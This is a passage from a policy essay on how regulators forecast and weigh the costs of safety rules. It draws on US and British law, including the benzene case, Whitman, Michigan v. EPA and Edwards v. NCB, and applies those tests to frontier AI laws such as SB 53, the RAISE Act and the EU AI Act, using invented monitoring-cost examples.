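Like the vinyl chloride plants, the textile mills and most of the foundries met their standards using cheaper methods than forecast. The smelters saved money largely by not doing what OSHA required. Sixteen years after the standard, lead levels in the air at most smelters still exceeded even the old, looser limit.

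### Why forecasts are wrong

A regulator that expects a court challenge has to show that firms can meet the rule, so it usually estimates the cost of a method that already exists. Firms will use that method only if they can't find a cheaper one. The estimate is therefore closer to the maximum cost than to the average, even if everyone involved is honest.

The gap between the actual cost and that maximum depends on how much choice the rule leaves developers. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that letting firms choose their own method generally lowers the cost. California's SB 53 lets a developer design its own safety framework, which leaves room for savings that no forecaster would predict. A fixed 60-day wait before a developer may use a new model leaves almost no such room, because better preparation might make the wait easier to manage but can't shorten it.

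Regulators also get much of their data from the firms they regulate, which gain from a high estimate if it leads to a weaker rule. Harrington and colleagues point out that a firm may also overestimate innocently. Until the rule is final, it has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it quotes the price of equipment it could buy today. Estimates from regulators and industry can differ widely. In 1994, California's air regulator forecast that low-emission technology would add $114 to the cost of making a car, while the industry estimated $788. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83.

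Regulators are more likely to correct underestimates of a rule's cost than overestimates, because firms complain about underestimates and hardly anyone complains about overestimates. Rules also often get weaker after the regulator has estimated their cost. Morgenstern and Landy, whom Harrington and colleagues cite, found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all twelve rules they examined. The same can happen with AI laws. A cost estimate for the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it would have been too high for the lighter final version.

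A low final cost does not prove that the original forecast was wrong at the time. If firms win a two-year delay and use it to develop a cheaper method, the rule will cost less than it would have on the original date. Harrington and colleagues suspect that this explains some famous overestimates. But delay doesn't always bring costs below the forecast. America's enhanced vehicle inspection programme started well after its original 1992 deadline, and regulators had still underestimated its cost per vehicle.

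Cost estimates that prove too low mainly do so because they leave something out. Fraas and Lutter, also cited in the 1999 draft, found that the EPA had estimated the cost of three hazardous waste rules without counting items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, because it wasn't sure whether the rules covered them. They did, and later exempting these items saved an estimated $200 million. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but overestimated how well they would work. It had forecast a total cost of $135 million, but the spread of one potato virus alone may have cost more than $100 million, and potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use.

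Other costs, such as lost innovation and the time managers divert from the business to compliance, are hard to attach to any particular rule. Harrington and colleagues list both among the costs that official estimates leave out. Estimates of some of these hidden costs vary widely. Joshi and colleagues found that a dollar of reported spending on pollution control at American steel plants could raise total costs by as much as $12. Morgenstern and colleagues looked at 11 industries and put the increase at 80 cents, which would mean that firms recovered part of the dollar through savings elsewhere.

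For frontier AI, the bigger worry is probably that estimates leave out costs. The Future Society counted salaries and fees but not delay, which could cost a large developer hundreds of times as much. The vinyl chloride limit also stayed at 1 ppm while engineers at the chemical plants got better at meeting it, but a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities may require harder tests with each new generation of models. Better methods would lower the cost of a given test, but developers might soon have to replace it with a harder one.

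### The 17% figure for the EU AI Act

Critics and scholars often repeat the claim that the EU AI Act adds up to 17% to the cost of AI. The figure goes back to a study for the European Commission by Laurer and colleagues (2021), but two later papers that cite the study describe it differently. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives it as an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives it as up to 17% of an AI system's total expense. For a system that costs €1 million before compliance, a 17% overhead is €170,000, but if compliance makes up 17% of the total expense, it comes to about €205,000.

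Neither paper specifies which firms the 17% applies to, or how much of the required work those firms were already doing. Both present it as a maximum, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical firm would pay. It also can't account for the Act's duties for general-purpose models, because EU negotiators were still arguing over those duties in December 2023, more than two years after the estimate.

Applying the 17% figure to a frontier model gives an absurd result. The Future Society estimated the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations at €1.99 billion. Seventeen per cent of that is €338 million, about 240 times its own estimate for evaluating and documenting such a model. Delay and security could push a developer's real costs that high, but the 17% figure doesn't include either.

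Both papers also cite a maximum of €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into compliance. Yew and colleagues use the words "put differently" to present the 17% as a restatement of this amount, but the two could match only for a system that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For The Future Society's largest model, €400,000 is 0.02% of the investment. A lobbyist can quote the percentage to make the Act look ruinous, and a supporter can quote the euros, but a legislator would learn little about frontier developers from either figure.

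### Asking chatbots for an estimate

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a piece for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that official cost forecasts for AI rules are too low. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours of work needed to comply with two new sets of requirements under California's privacy law and a proposed federal reporting rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed the federal rule for developers of advanced models.

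| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal: reports on advanced models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but for the first year this is true only of Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule is below the official one, and its ranges for California start below the official figures. The chatbots' estimates agree more in later years. For the risk assessments, California expects 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimates 40 to 150 and Claude and Grok estimate 150 to 240.

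The comparison can't show which estimates are right, because Rinehart had no record of the hours any company actually worked. Agreement among the chatbots is weak evidence, since they may have been trained on the same public complaints about red tape. Rinehart concedes that all the estimates are "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a rough check.

The official figure for the federal rule is also uncertain. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 of them to report. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If five companies reported, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. Three industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, though they had an interest in saying so. The amount in dispute is very small for a frontier developer. Even 1,140 hours at $100.61, the hourly wage that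 California's economists used for lawyers, comes to about $115,000, less than Anthropic earned in an average minute in the third quarter of 2026.

Rinehart's ten-year totals, which run to tens of billions of dollars, appear to be ten times too high. They cover the about 52,000 businesses under California's privacy law. California's economists estimated that risk assessments would cost these businesses $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. That adds up to at most $765 million over ten years before discounting, but Rinehart gives a discounted total of up to $7 billion. His totals for the chatbots' estimates contain the same tenfold error.

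Developers' own records would be much better evidence. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so a large developer in California can now work out how many hours its staff spent on the framework and on each transparency report. To test a forecast, it would have to subtract the work it already did for its system cards and separate setup costs from the cost of complying for each new model. An outsider would also need to check that the developer had done everything the law required, because a low figure might only reflect incomplete compliance, as it did at the lead smelters.

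## What tests decide how much cost a safety rule may impose?

Safety law has four main tests for deciding whether a rule's cost is too high. Some statutes require the regulator to consider only the risk, not the cost. A feasibility test lets a rule be as strict as the industry can technically achieve and afford. A cost-benefit test allows a rule only if its expected benefits at least equal its costs. A gross disproportion test requires a safeguard unless its cost is far greater than the risk it removes.

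The tests can produce different results for the same safeguard. Suppose a frontier developer with revenue of $40 billion a year could monitor its models more closely for $400 million a year (all the figures here are invented). The monitoring would cut the annual chance that a model causes a $100 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.3%. The $100 billion includes the value the regulator puts on lives. At $10 million a life, a round figure close to those US agencies have used, 10,000 deaths alone would amount to $100 billion.

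### Ignoring cost: air pollution

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states argued in court that it should have considered the cost of the new limits. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc* (2001). Justice Scalia reasoned that Congress had expressly told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, so it would have done the same here if it had wanted to. Most of the Act's other air-quality duties depend on the limits, and he did not believe Congress would have used vague words like "requisite" to settle such a basic matter.

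The challengers' best argument was that a very strict limit might itself harm health, by closing whole industries and leaving the workers who lost their jobs poorer and sicker. Scalia accepted that this could happen but found that Congress had provided for it elsewhere. The 1970 Act let the EPA waive a plant's deadline if the necessary controls were unavailable and the plant was essential to public health or welfare. It also required the EPA to give car manufacturers time to develop the technology before new standards took effect, and to consider what compliance would cost in that period. Cost could therefore affect when and how polluters had to act, but not how clean the air had to be.

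A regulator applying this approach to the monitoring example would first decide what yearly chance of the accident is acceptable. If even 0.3% is too high (about 3% over ten years), the developer must do more than add the monitoring, whatever the expense. If 0.5% is already acceptable, the regulator has no grounds to require the monitoring, even if it costs almost nothing.

The acceptable level is hard to choose. For some pollutants, scientists cannot find a concentration that harms nobody, so a regulator forbidden to consider cost has no obvious place to stop short of zero. Resources' *Clean Air Is the Sky the Limit*, a commentary on the ruling, asks how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for an "appealing, and expensive, faith" in clean air. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result in Whitman, wrote that the Act does not demand zero risk, and that the EPA can consider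 how serious a health effect is and which risks people ordinarily accept. AI regulators would face the same difficulty, because any model useful to a biologist probably carries some risk of misuse.

### Feasibility: benzene, cotton dust and lead

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no study showing that it did at 10 ppm. Its policy was to presume that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless there was clear proof of one, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

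The US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in 1980. No opinion had the full support of a majority, but later courts have followed Justice Stevens's lead opinion. He wrote that before OSHA considers what is feasible, it must show that current exposure levels more likely than not pose a "significant risk" to workers. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

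OSHA might have met that standard with the industry's own evidence. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. But OSHA rejected the estimate and never found that a risk of that size was significant. Stevens did not require regulators to show anything close to scientific certainty, and he allowed them to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. An AI regulator would depend on that freedom, since it could not estimate the risk by counting past AI catastrophes.

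Justice Powell thought the Act also ruled out spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits, but Stevens left that question open. The US Supreme Court answered it a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), a challenge to OSHA's limit on cotton dust. The textile companies argued that OSHA had to weigh the limit's costs against its benefits. The court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already done the weighing by putting workers' health above every other consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

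In 1976 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, said that judging economic feasibility meant weighing "all relevant cost and benefit factors". In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) the commission acknowledged that the Supreme Court had since interpreted "feasible" to rule out such weighing.

If feasibility does not depend on benefits, it needs some other limit. The usual definition is in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, the D.C. Circuit's August 1980 ruling on OSHA's lead standard. OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the cost and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A standard can be feasible even if it bankrupts some marginal firms. It can also require technology that firms have not yet developed, if the evidence suggests that a typical firm will be able to meet the limit in most of its operations.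 According to Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case (1980), OSHA first proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air and then adopted 50. The court upheld most of the rule, but its finding that secondary smelters could comply looks less secure in hindsight because many of them failed to do so.

The monitoring in the example costs 1% of the developer's revenue. In its analyses, OSHA has long treated costs below 1% of revenue or 10% of profit as a sign that a rule is affordable, and looked more closely at anything higher. The monitoring is at the revenue threshold, and a company whose sales are growing quickly could almost certainly pay for it. The profit measure works badly for frontier developers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so any new cost would have exceeded 10% of its profit, even though the company could clearly raise money.

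The "significant risk" requirement might be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Stevens's examples concern the chance that one exposed person dies. If the accident in the example killed 10,000 Americans, a 0.5% yearly chance of it would mean 50 expected deaths a year in a country of about 340 million people. Each person's risk over 45 years would be roughly 1 in 150,000, far below the one in a thousand that Stevens thought might be significant. A regulator that looked only at individual risk could dismiss a danger that would kill thousands of people at once. Stevens said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", so a court might accept a different measure for catastrophes, but a legislature could remove the doubt by basing significance on the accident's total harm.

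### Weighing costs against benefits

Since 1981, American presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, an agency may adopt a rule only after finding, with reasons, that the benefits justify the costs, unless a statute says otherwise. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the agency's analysis before the agency issues the rule. A statute bars the EPA from using cost to choose its air quality limits, but the agency still estimates the cost for OIRA.

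The monitoring fails this test. It lowers the chance of the $100 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, an expected benefit of $200 million a year, which is half of what the monitoring costs.

Courts can also require an agency to consider cost if its statute is vague. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found doing so "appropriate and necessary", and the EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that ignoring cost was unreasonable, because a rule that does far more harm than good is not appropriate. Justice Kagan replied for the dissenters that the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the emission limits.

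In that case, the comparison of costs and benefits also depended heavily on which benefits counted. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits it could put a dollar value on from cutting mercury and the other toxic pollutants were only $4 million to $6 million. But the equipment that removes these pollutants also removes fine particles and sulphur dioxide, and including those reductions raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The court did not decide whether the EPA could count the additional benefits. A regulator could face a similar question with AI. Monitoring that a law requires to prevent catastrophes may also catch ordinary fraud, and the regulator would have to decide whether to count the money saved.

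After *Michigan*, an agency with a duty to do what is "appropriate" must give some consideration to cost, but it has considerable choice in how. The majority did not require the EPA to put a dollar value on every effect. Packard distinguishes formal cost-benefit analysis from an informal kind, and both from feasibility analysis, another way to consider cost.

### Gross disproportion in British law

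The British test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Part of the side of an underground road in a coal mine fell on a miner named Edwards and killed him, and his widow sued the Board. The law required mine owners to make their roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled for Mrs Edwards because the Board should have considered the danger on this road and the cost of securing it alone.

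Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the safeguard only if it can show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. It must make this comparison before any accident happens. Because Asquith included time, an AI developer could count a delayed release as part of the sacrifice.

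The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the "reasonably practicable" standard to almost every British employer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, has never fixed how far a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions factors that it put to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. For risks to workers, a safeguard might be required even if it cost up to three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor ranged from about two where the risk was low to ten where it was high.

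At a factor of three, the developer would have to spend up to $600 million a year to remove $200 million of expected harm, so it must pay for the $400 million of monitoring. At a factor of two, the limit is $400 million and the case is borderline. Under HSE's guidance, an employer's ability to pay is also irrelevant. A developer with a twentieth of the revenue would therefore have to buy the same monitoring if its models posed the same risk, even though it would cost 20% of its revenue.

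The British system also has an upper limit on risk, above which cost hardly matters. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE proposed that an industrial site should not have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The American state laws on frontier AI define a catastrophic risk by almost the same number of casualties. HSE wrote its limit for sites such as chemical plants, so it does not automatically apply to AI models. If it did, the developer's remaining risk of 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, would be fifteen times too high. The developer would then have to reduce the risk further or stop, and there would be no need to argue about factors of two or three.

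Changing one estimate can change the tests' results. If the accident would cause $300 billion of damage instead of $100 billion, and everything else stays the same, the expected benefit of the monitoring rises to $600 million a year.

| Test | What decides the matter | $100 billion accident | $300 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ignored | Whether a 0.3% yearly risk is acceptable | Depends on the level chosen | Same, though the acceptable level may be lower |
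| Feasibility | Cost of 1% of revenue | Required | Required |
| Cost-benefit | $400 million against the expected benefit | Not required: benefit is $200 million | Required: benefit is $600 million |
| Gross disproportion, factor of three | $400 million against three times the benefit | Required: limit is $600 million | Required: limit is $1.8 billion |

The cost-benefit verdict reverses at $200 billion in damage, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the first major AI accident would cost more or less than that. The feasibility verdict is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the size of the benefit once the risk is significant. This makes the feasibility test easier to apply, but it is also the main objection to it.

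### The dispute over feasibility

In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), University of Chicago law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that the feasibility test makes rules too strict in some industries and too weak in others, because what an industry can afford has little to do with how much harm it causes. The test may require a rich industry to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to remove a small risk, while letting an industry that barely breaks even go on doing serious harm because a proper safeguard would put it out of business.

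Both errors are possible in AI. If the monitoring lowered the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident by only 0.01 percentage points, it would still be feasible at 1% of revenue, but it would cost $400 million a year to prevent just $10 million of expected harm. Now suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the only effective safeguard costs $24 billion a year, or 60% of the developer's revenue. If every developer had to pay that much, the industry probably could not survive, so the rule would fail the feasibility test. Yet the safeguard would prevent up to $100 billion of expected harm a year, about four times its cost, so in this case the cost-benefit test would be stricter on developers.

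Masur and Posner also object to the special weight the test gives to closures. Losing a job does real damage, but they think a regulator should estimate that damage and include it with the other costs. The test also depends on how the regulator defines the industry. An industry that includes every company selling AI products would survive almost any rule on frontier models, but if it includes only the handful of companies that train such models, the failure of a single one could change its competitive structure.

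David Driesen, an environmental lawyer, defended the test in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). He thinks plant closures deserve special weight because a small group of workers may lose most of their income, while costs that don't force a closure are spread thinly over customers and shareholders. He argues that it is fair to ask a large group to bear small losses so that a few people do not suffer illness or death. He also rejects the charge that the test ignores benefits, because legislators and regulators apply it to hazards they have already found to be serious. And he doubts that cost-benefit analysis does better in practice, since many benefits of health rules never receive a monetary value and agencies can spend years arguing about the rest.

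Driesen's argument from fairness is weaker for frontier AI than for factories. Engineers at a frontier developer are well paid and can find other work more easily than most steelworkers can, and investors knew they were taking a risk. His practical argument is stronger, because a regulator can find out what a safeguard costs and what a developer earns but can't observe the chance of a catastrophe. The second invented model is still a problem for him. If an industry cannot operate without a large risk of enormous harm to other people, avoiding its closure is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard.

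### Catastrophes with unknown probabilities

In the worked example, everyone knew the chance of the accident, but nobody knows the chance of most AI catastrophes. If the monitoring still removes two-fifths of the risk, whatever its size, and experts' estimates of the yearly chance range from 0.01% to 1%, the expected benefit ranges from $4 million to $400 million a year. A cost-benefit analyst could use the highest estimate to show that the monitoring breaks even, or the lowest to show that it wastes 99% of the money.

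One response is break-even analysis, which works backwards from the cost. Let p be the yearly chance of the accident without monitoring and D the damage. The monitoring is worth its cost if 0.4 × p × D is at least $400 million, so p × D must be at least $1 billion. For damage of $100 billion, the chance must be at least 1% a year, and for $1 trillion, at least 0.1%. A regulator then only has to judge whether the true chance is above or below that level. The judge Richard Posner used a related method in *Catastrophe* (2004). He divided what governments spend on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause, to find the probability implied by their spending.

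Break-even analysis works less well if the damage has no clear upper limit. Suppose a $100 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an accident ten times worse is always ten times less likely. Each size of accident then adds the same $1 billion to the expected yearly loss. The total is $3 billion if the analyst stops at $10 trillion accidents, but $5 billion if the analyst includes accidents of up to $1,000 trillion. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected loss from climate change could grow without limit in this way if the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough. The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions about how fast the probabilities fall and how bad total ruin would be. An AI regulator would still have to decide which assumptions are right for AI.

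Human extinction is the extreme case. At $10 million a life, the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, not counting other countries or future generations. The $400 million of monitoring would then be worth buying if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 3 million and monitoring cut it by two-fifths. Supporters of strict rules can reasonably say that the risk may be at least that large, but nobody can show that it is, and the same reasoning would justify almost any safeguard that someone claims might prevent extinction. A regulator needs some evidence that the safeguard reduces the risk before multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

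Critics of cost-benefit analysis conclude that regulators should not calculate expected losses when the probabilities are unknown. Regulators can instead pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, accepts maximin for some catastrophes but warns that precautions can have terrible worst cases too. For example, if a safeguard delays a model that would have helped to stop a pandemic, maximin no longer clearly favours the safeguard.

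A more moderate reply is that society should pay extra to avoid very large losses, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss. This could justify something like the British factor of three, but a common economic model gives smaller numbers for the following examples. The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income. If losses fall evenly across a $30 trillion economy, the model supports paying about 1.5 times the expected harm to prevent an accident that costs a third of the economy, and less than 1% more than the expected harm to prevent a $100 billion accident. The multiplier would be larger if the losses fell mainly on a few people, as deaths do, unless the value put on each life already allows for that.

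The other tests also depend on unknown probabilities. The gross disproportion test requires an estimate of the risk, and a factor of three or even ten is little help when estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A regulator that ignores cost still needs some idea of how large the remaining risk is to judge whether it is acceptable. The feasibility test requires the least evidence about risk, because the regulator only has to show that the risk is significant, not how far the safeguard will reduce it.

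### Would federal cost-benefit review stop an AI rule?

If a US agency wrote rules for frontier AI, its cost-benefit analysis would count slower innovation as a cost, and the benefits would come largely from preventing accidents that have never happened. A researcher who studied the question in mid-2024 concluded that the analysis was unlikely to stop such a rule. The study drew on published research and conversations with administrative lawyers, and it covered the agency's rulemaking, OIRA's review and a challenge in court.

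Its reasons have as much to do with how little the analysis affects rules as with how fair it is. Agencies often write the analysis after they have decided on the rule. Of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018, only 37 put a number on at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies withdrew about 6% of rules, for any reason, during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally returned fewer than 1%. OIRA has less chance to weaken a rule if the analysis is too thin to support any particular change, or if the president wants the rule.

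Courts strike down about 30% of the rules that opponents challenge, but mostly on grounds other than cost. Judges generally accept an agency's analysis if the agency gives a reason for each choice. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulator's rule on data collection, although the regulator had not quantified the benefit of preventing a crisis. The court said the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein has suggested that even a rule costing $600 million could survive on that basis if it reduced the risk of a financial crisis. This is encouraging for an agency that wants to regulate AI to prevent catastrophes, because the benefit of preventing them is just as hard to measure.

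The researcher called their own understanding of the subject "rickety", and many of the study's judgements came from reading or talking to only two to four people. The researcher was also unsure how much particular judges would defer to agencies and what a second Trump administration would do. Both questions matter more now than in 2024. Shortly before the study appeared, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The researcher had thought Trump might bring back caps on the total cost of rules, and in January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to keep the combined cost of new rules below zero. Under such a cap, an AI rule could fail because of its cost even if its benefits were larger.

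None of this affects California, New York or Illinois. OIRA reviews the rules of federal agencies, not statutes passed by Congress or the states.

### What the AI laws say

None of the current AI laws clearly adopts any of the four tests. The three state laws mostly leave the question open, because they do not specify how far a developer's framework must reduce the risk. In California, a developer that decides the $400 million of monitoring is too expensive can leave it out of its framework. It would break the law if it promised the monitoring and did not carry it out, or if it misled the public about the risk. The Illinois audit will check compliance, not whether the developer should have spent more.

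*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the state's expert advisers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sounds closer to a cost-benefit test when it recommends that rules "balance the technology's benefits and material risks". But a cost-benefit test compares the good and bad effects of a rule, not of the technology it governs, and a technology can do far more good than harm and still need a particular safeguard. The report also calls for policymakers to use modelling and simulations as well as evidence of past harm, a freedom similar to the one Stevens gave OSHA in the benzene case.

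Earlier American bills would have set a standard for the risk itself. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final act has no such ban. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid such risks. American courts often interpret reasonable care using a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that formula, the developer in the example could leave out the monitoring if the accident would cost $100 billion, but not if it would cost $300 billion.

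The test for "unreasonable risk" in American chemical law used to include cost and now excludes it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed such a risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that the benefits justified the cost. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase but told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA now considers cost only later, when it chooses how to restrict the chemical.

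The EU AI Act uses several standards. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The first duty resembles the technical half of a feasibility test, although the Act does not specify when a measure becomes too expensive. The duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk are looser. Their cybersecurity, for example, need only be "adequate". The Act's preamble adds that these providers' obligations should be "proportionate to the type of model provider", so the kind of company matters as well as the danger of its model.

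In EU law more generally, proportionality means that a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and free of disadvantages out of proportion to that aim. If two safeguards protect the public equally well, a regulator should therefore choose the cheaper one. Proportionality does not require benefits to exceed costs in money, and the EU's courts usually overturn a legislature's choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The test therefore does not settle whether to require the only effective safeguard when it costs twice its expected benefit, as the monitoring does in the example.

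The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to the approach in *Whitman*. Companies that sign it agree to define an acceptable level of systemic risk in advance, allow a margin of safety, and not go ahead with a model whose risk is higher. But each developer proposes its own acceptable level, so it can take cost into account. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets the limit rather than the polluter.

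## Whose costs should count, the developer's or society's?

A developer that calls a safety rule too expensive usually means too expensive for itself. But a weaker rule can cost other people more than it saves the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and prevents $10 million a year of expected harm. Of that harm, $1 million would fall on the developer and $9 million on outsiders. Without a rule, the developer won't spend $4 million to save itself $1 million. Skipping the safeguard leaves it $3 million a year better off and outsiders $9 million a year worse off.

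### External costs and consent

Economists have made this argument since Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which gave the example of sparks from railway engines that burned the woods beside the track. The railway saved money by not fitting a device to catch the sparks, and the owners of the woods paid for the damage. A rule that requires the safeguard moves the cost back to the company that creates the risk.

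The developer's cost still matters, because a dollar the developer spends counts the same toward efficiency as a dollar of damage to a hospital. If the safeguard cost $12 million, society would be spending that to avoid $10 million of harm. Outsiders would be safer, but the engineers who built the safeguard could have done something more useful.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that stopping a harmful activity hurts the people who gain from it, so the question is which harm is greater. He also argued that if the two sides could bargain at no cost, they would reach the efficient result no matter which side had the legal right. In the example, the outsiders would pay the developer $4 million to install the safeguard. With frontier AI that bargain is impossible, because the outsiders are billions of people who can't know which of them a model will harm. A court or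 regulator has to compare the harms for them.

Some people object to the developer's choice, whatever the total costs and benefits, because its customers chose its product but outsiders never agreed to the risk. Taken literally, this objection would forbid driving, since pedestrians haven't agreed to that risk either. The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that people may impose risks on each other when the risks are roughly mutual, as they are among drivers, but owe compensation when the risk runs one way. A handful of companies that endanger billions of people are closer to the one-way case, although many of those people also use AI. This is a good reason to give outsiders' losses more weight than the developer's, but a regulator can't work out from it how much more.

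### The polluter-pays principle

In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that polluters pay for the pollution controls that public authorities decide on. Its main aim was to stop governments from distorting trade by subsidising their own industries' controls. Two years later it accepted that governments could help polluters with the cost during a limited transition.

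The principle settles who pays for a safeguard but leaves the authorities to decide how strict the safeguard should be, so it can't show that a developer should have to buy the $12 million one. But if a safeguard is worth having, the principle counts against a developer that wants the public to subsidize it or live with the risk.

With AI it is also less obvious who the polluter is. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, both the criminal and the developer contributed to the damage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI regulation, gives a practical reason to start with the developer. The developer knows more than its customers about what the model can do and, unlike them, can change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Legal economists call a party so placed the cheapest cost avoider. The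 developer won't be the cheapest avoider of every harm, since only the hospital can keep backups of its own records.

The principle allows developers to pass the cost on to their customers through higher prices, because the price then includes the cost of making the product safe.

A government could instead make the developer pay for the damage after an accident, and leave it to decide which safeguards are worth buying. This works only if the developer can afford the damage. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, whether the accident costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the catastrophes that the state AI laws target, and rules that apply before an accident are most useful there.

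### Negligence law

Judge Learned Hand set out his test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, hit a tanker and sunk with a cargo of flour. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under his test, the owner was negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident times the loss (P × L). He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour, someone should have been aboard during working hours.

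In the opening example, B is $4 million. Even if P × L includes only the $9 million of harm to outsiders, the developer would be negligent to leave out the safeguard. If B were $12 million, it would not be. Hand's formula counts the developer's cost in full but gives it no more weight than anyone else's loss.

Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, was less willing to consider the cost of precautions. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, and she lost because the risk was so small. But Reid added that if a club could not play at a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all, however difficult the precautions were. On his view, a developer could cite its costs as a reason to neglect a small risk but not a substantial one.

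Another English case treats a company's gain differently from the public's. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), a fire crew rushed to free a woman trapped under a vehicle. They carried a heavy jack on the only lorry available, which wasn't equipped for it, and the jack slipped and injured a fireman. The Court of Appeal found that the fire service had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning thought the fireman would have won against a business with no emergency to deal with, because making a profit is a very different purpose from saving life. By that reasoning, a developer would have a poor defence if it skipped a test to beat a rival, but a better one if it did so to get a treatment to dying patients.

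### What the public gives up

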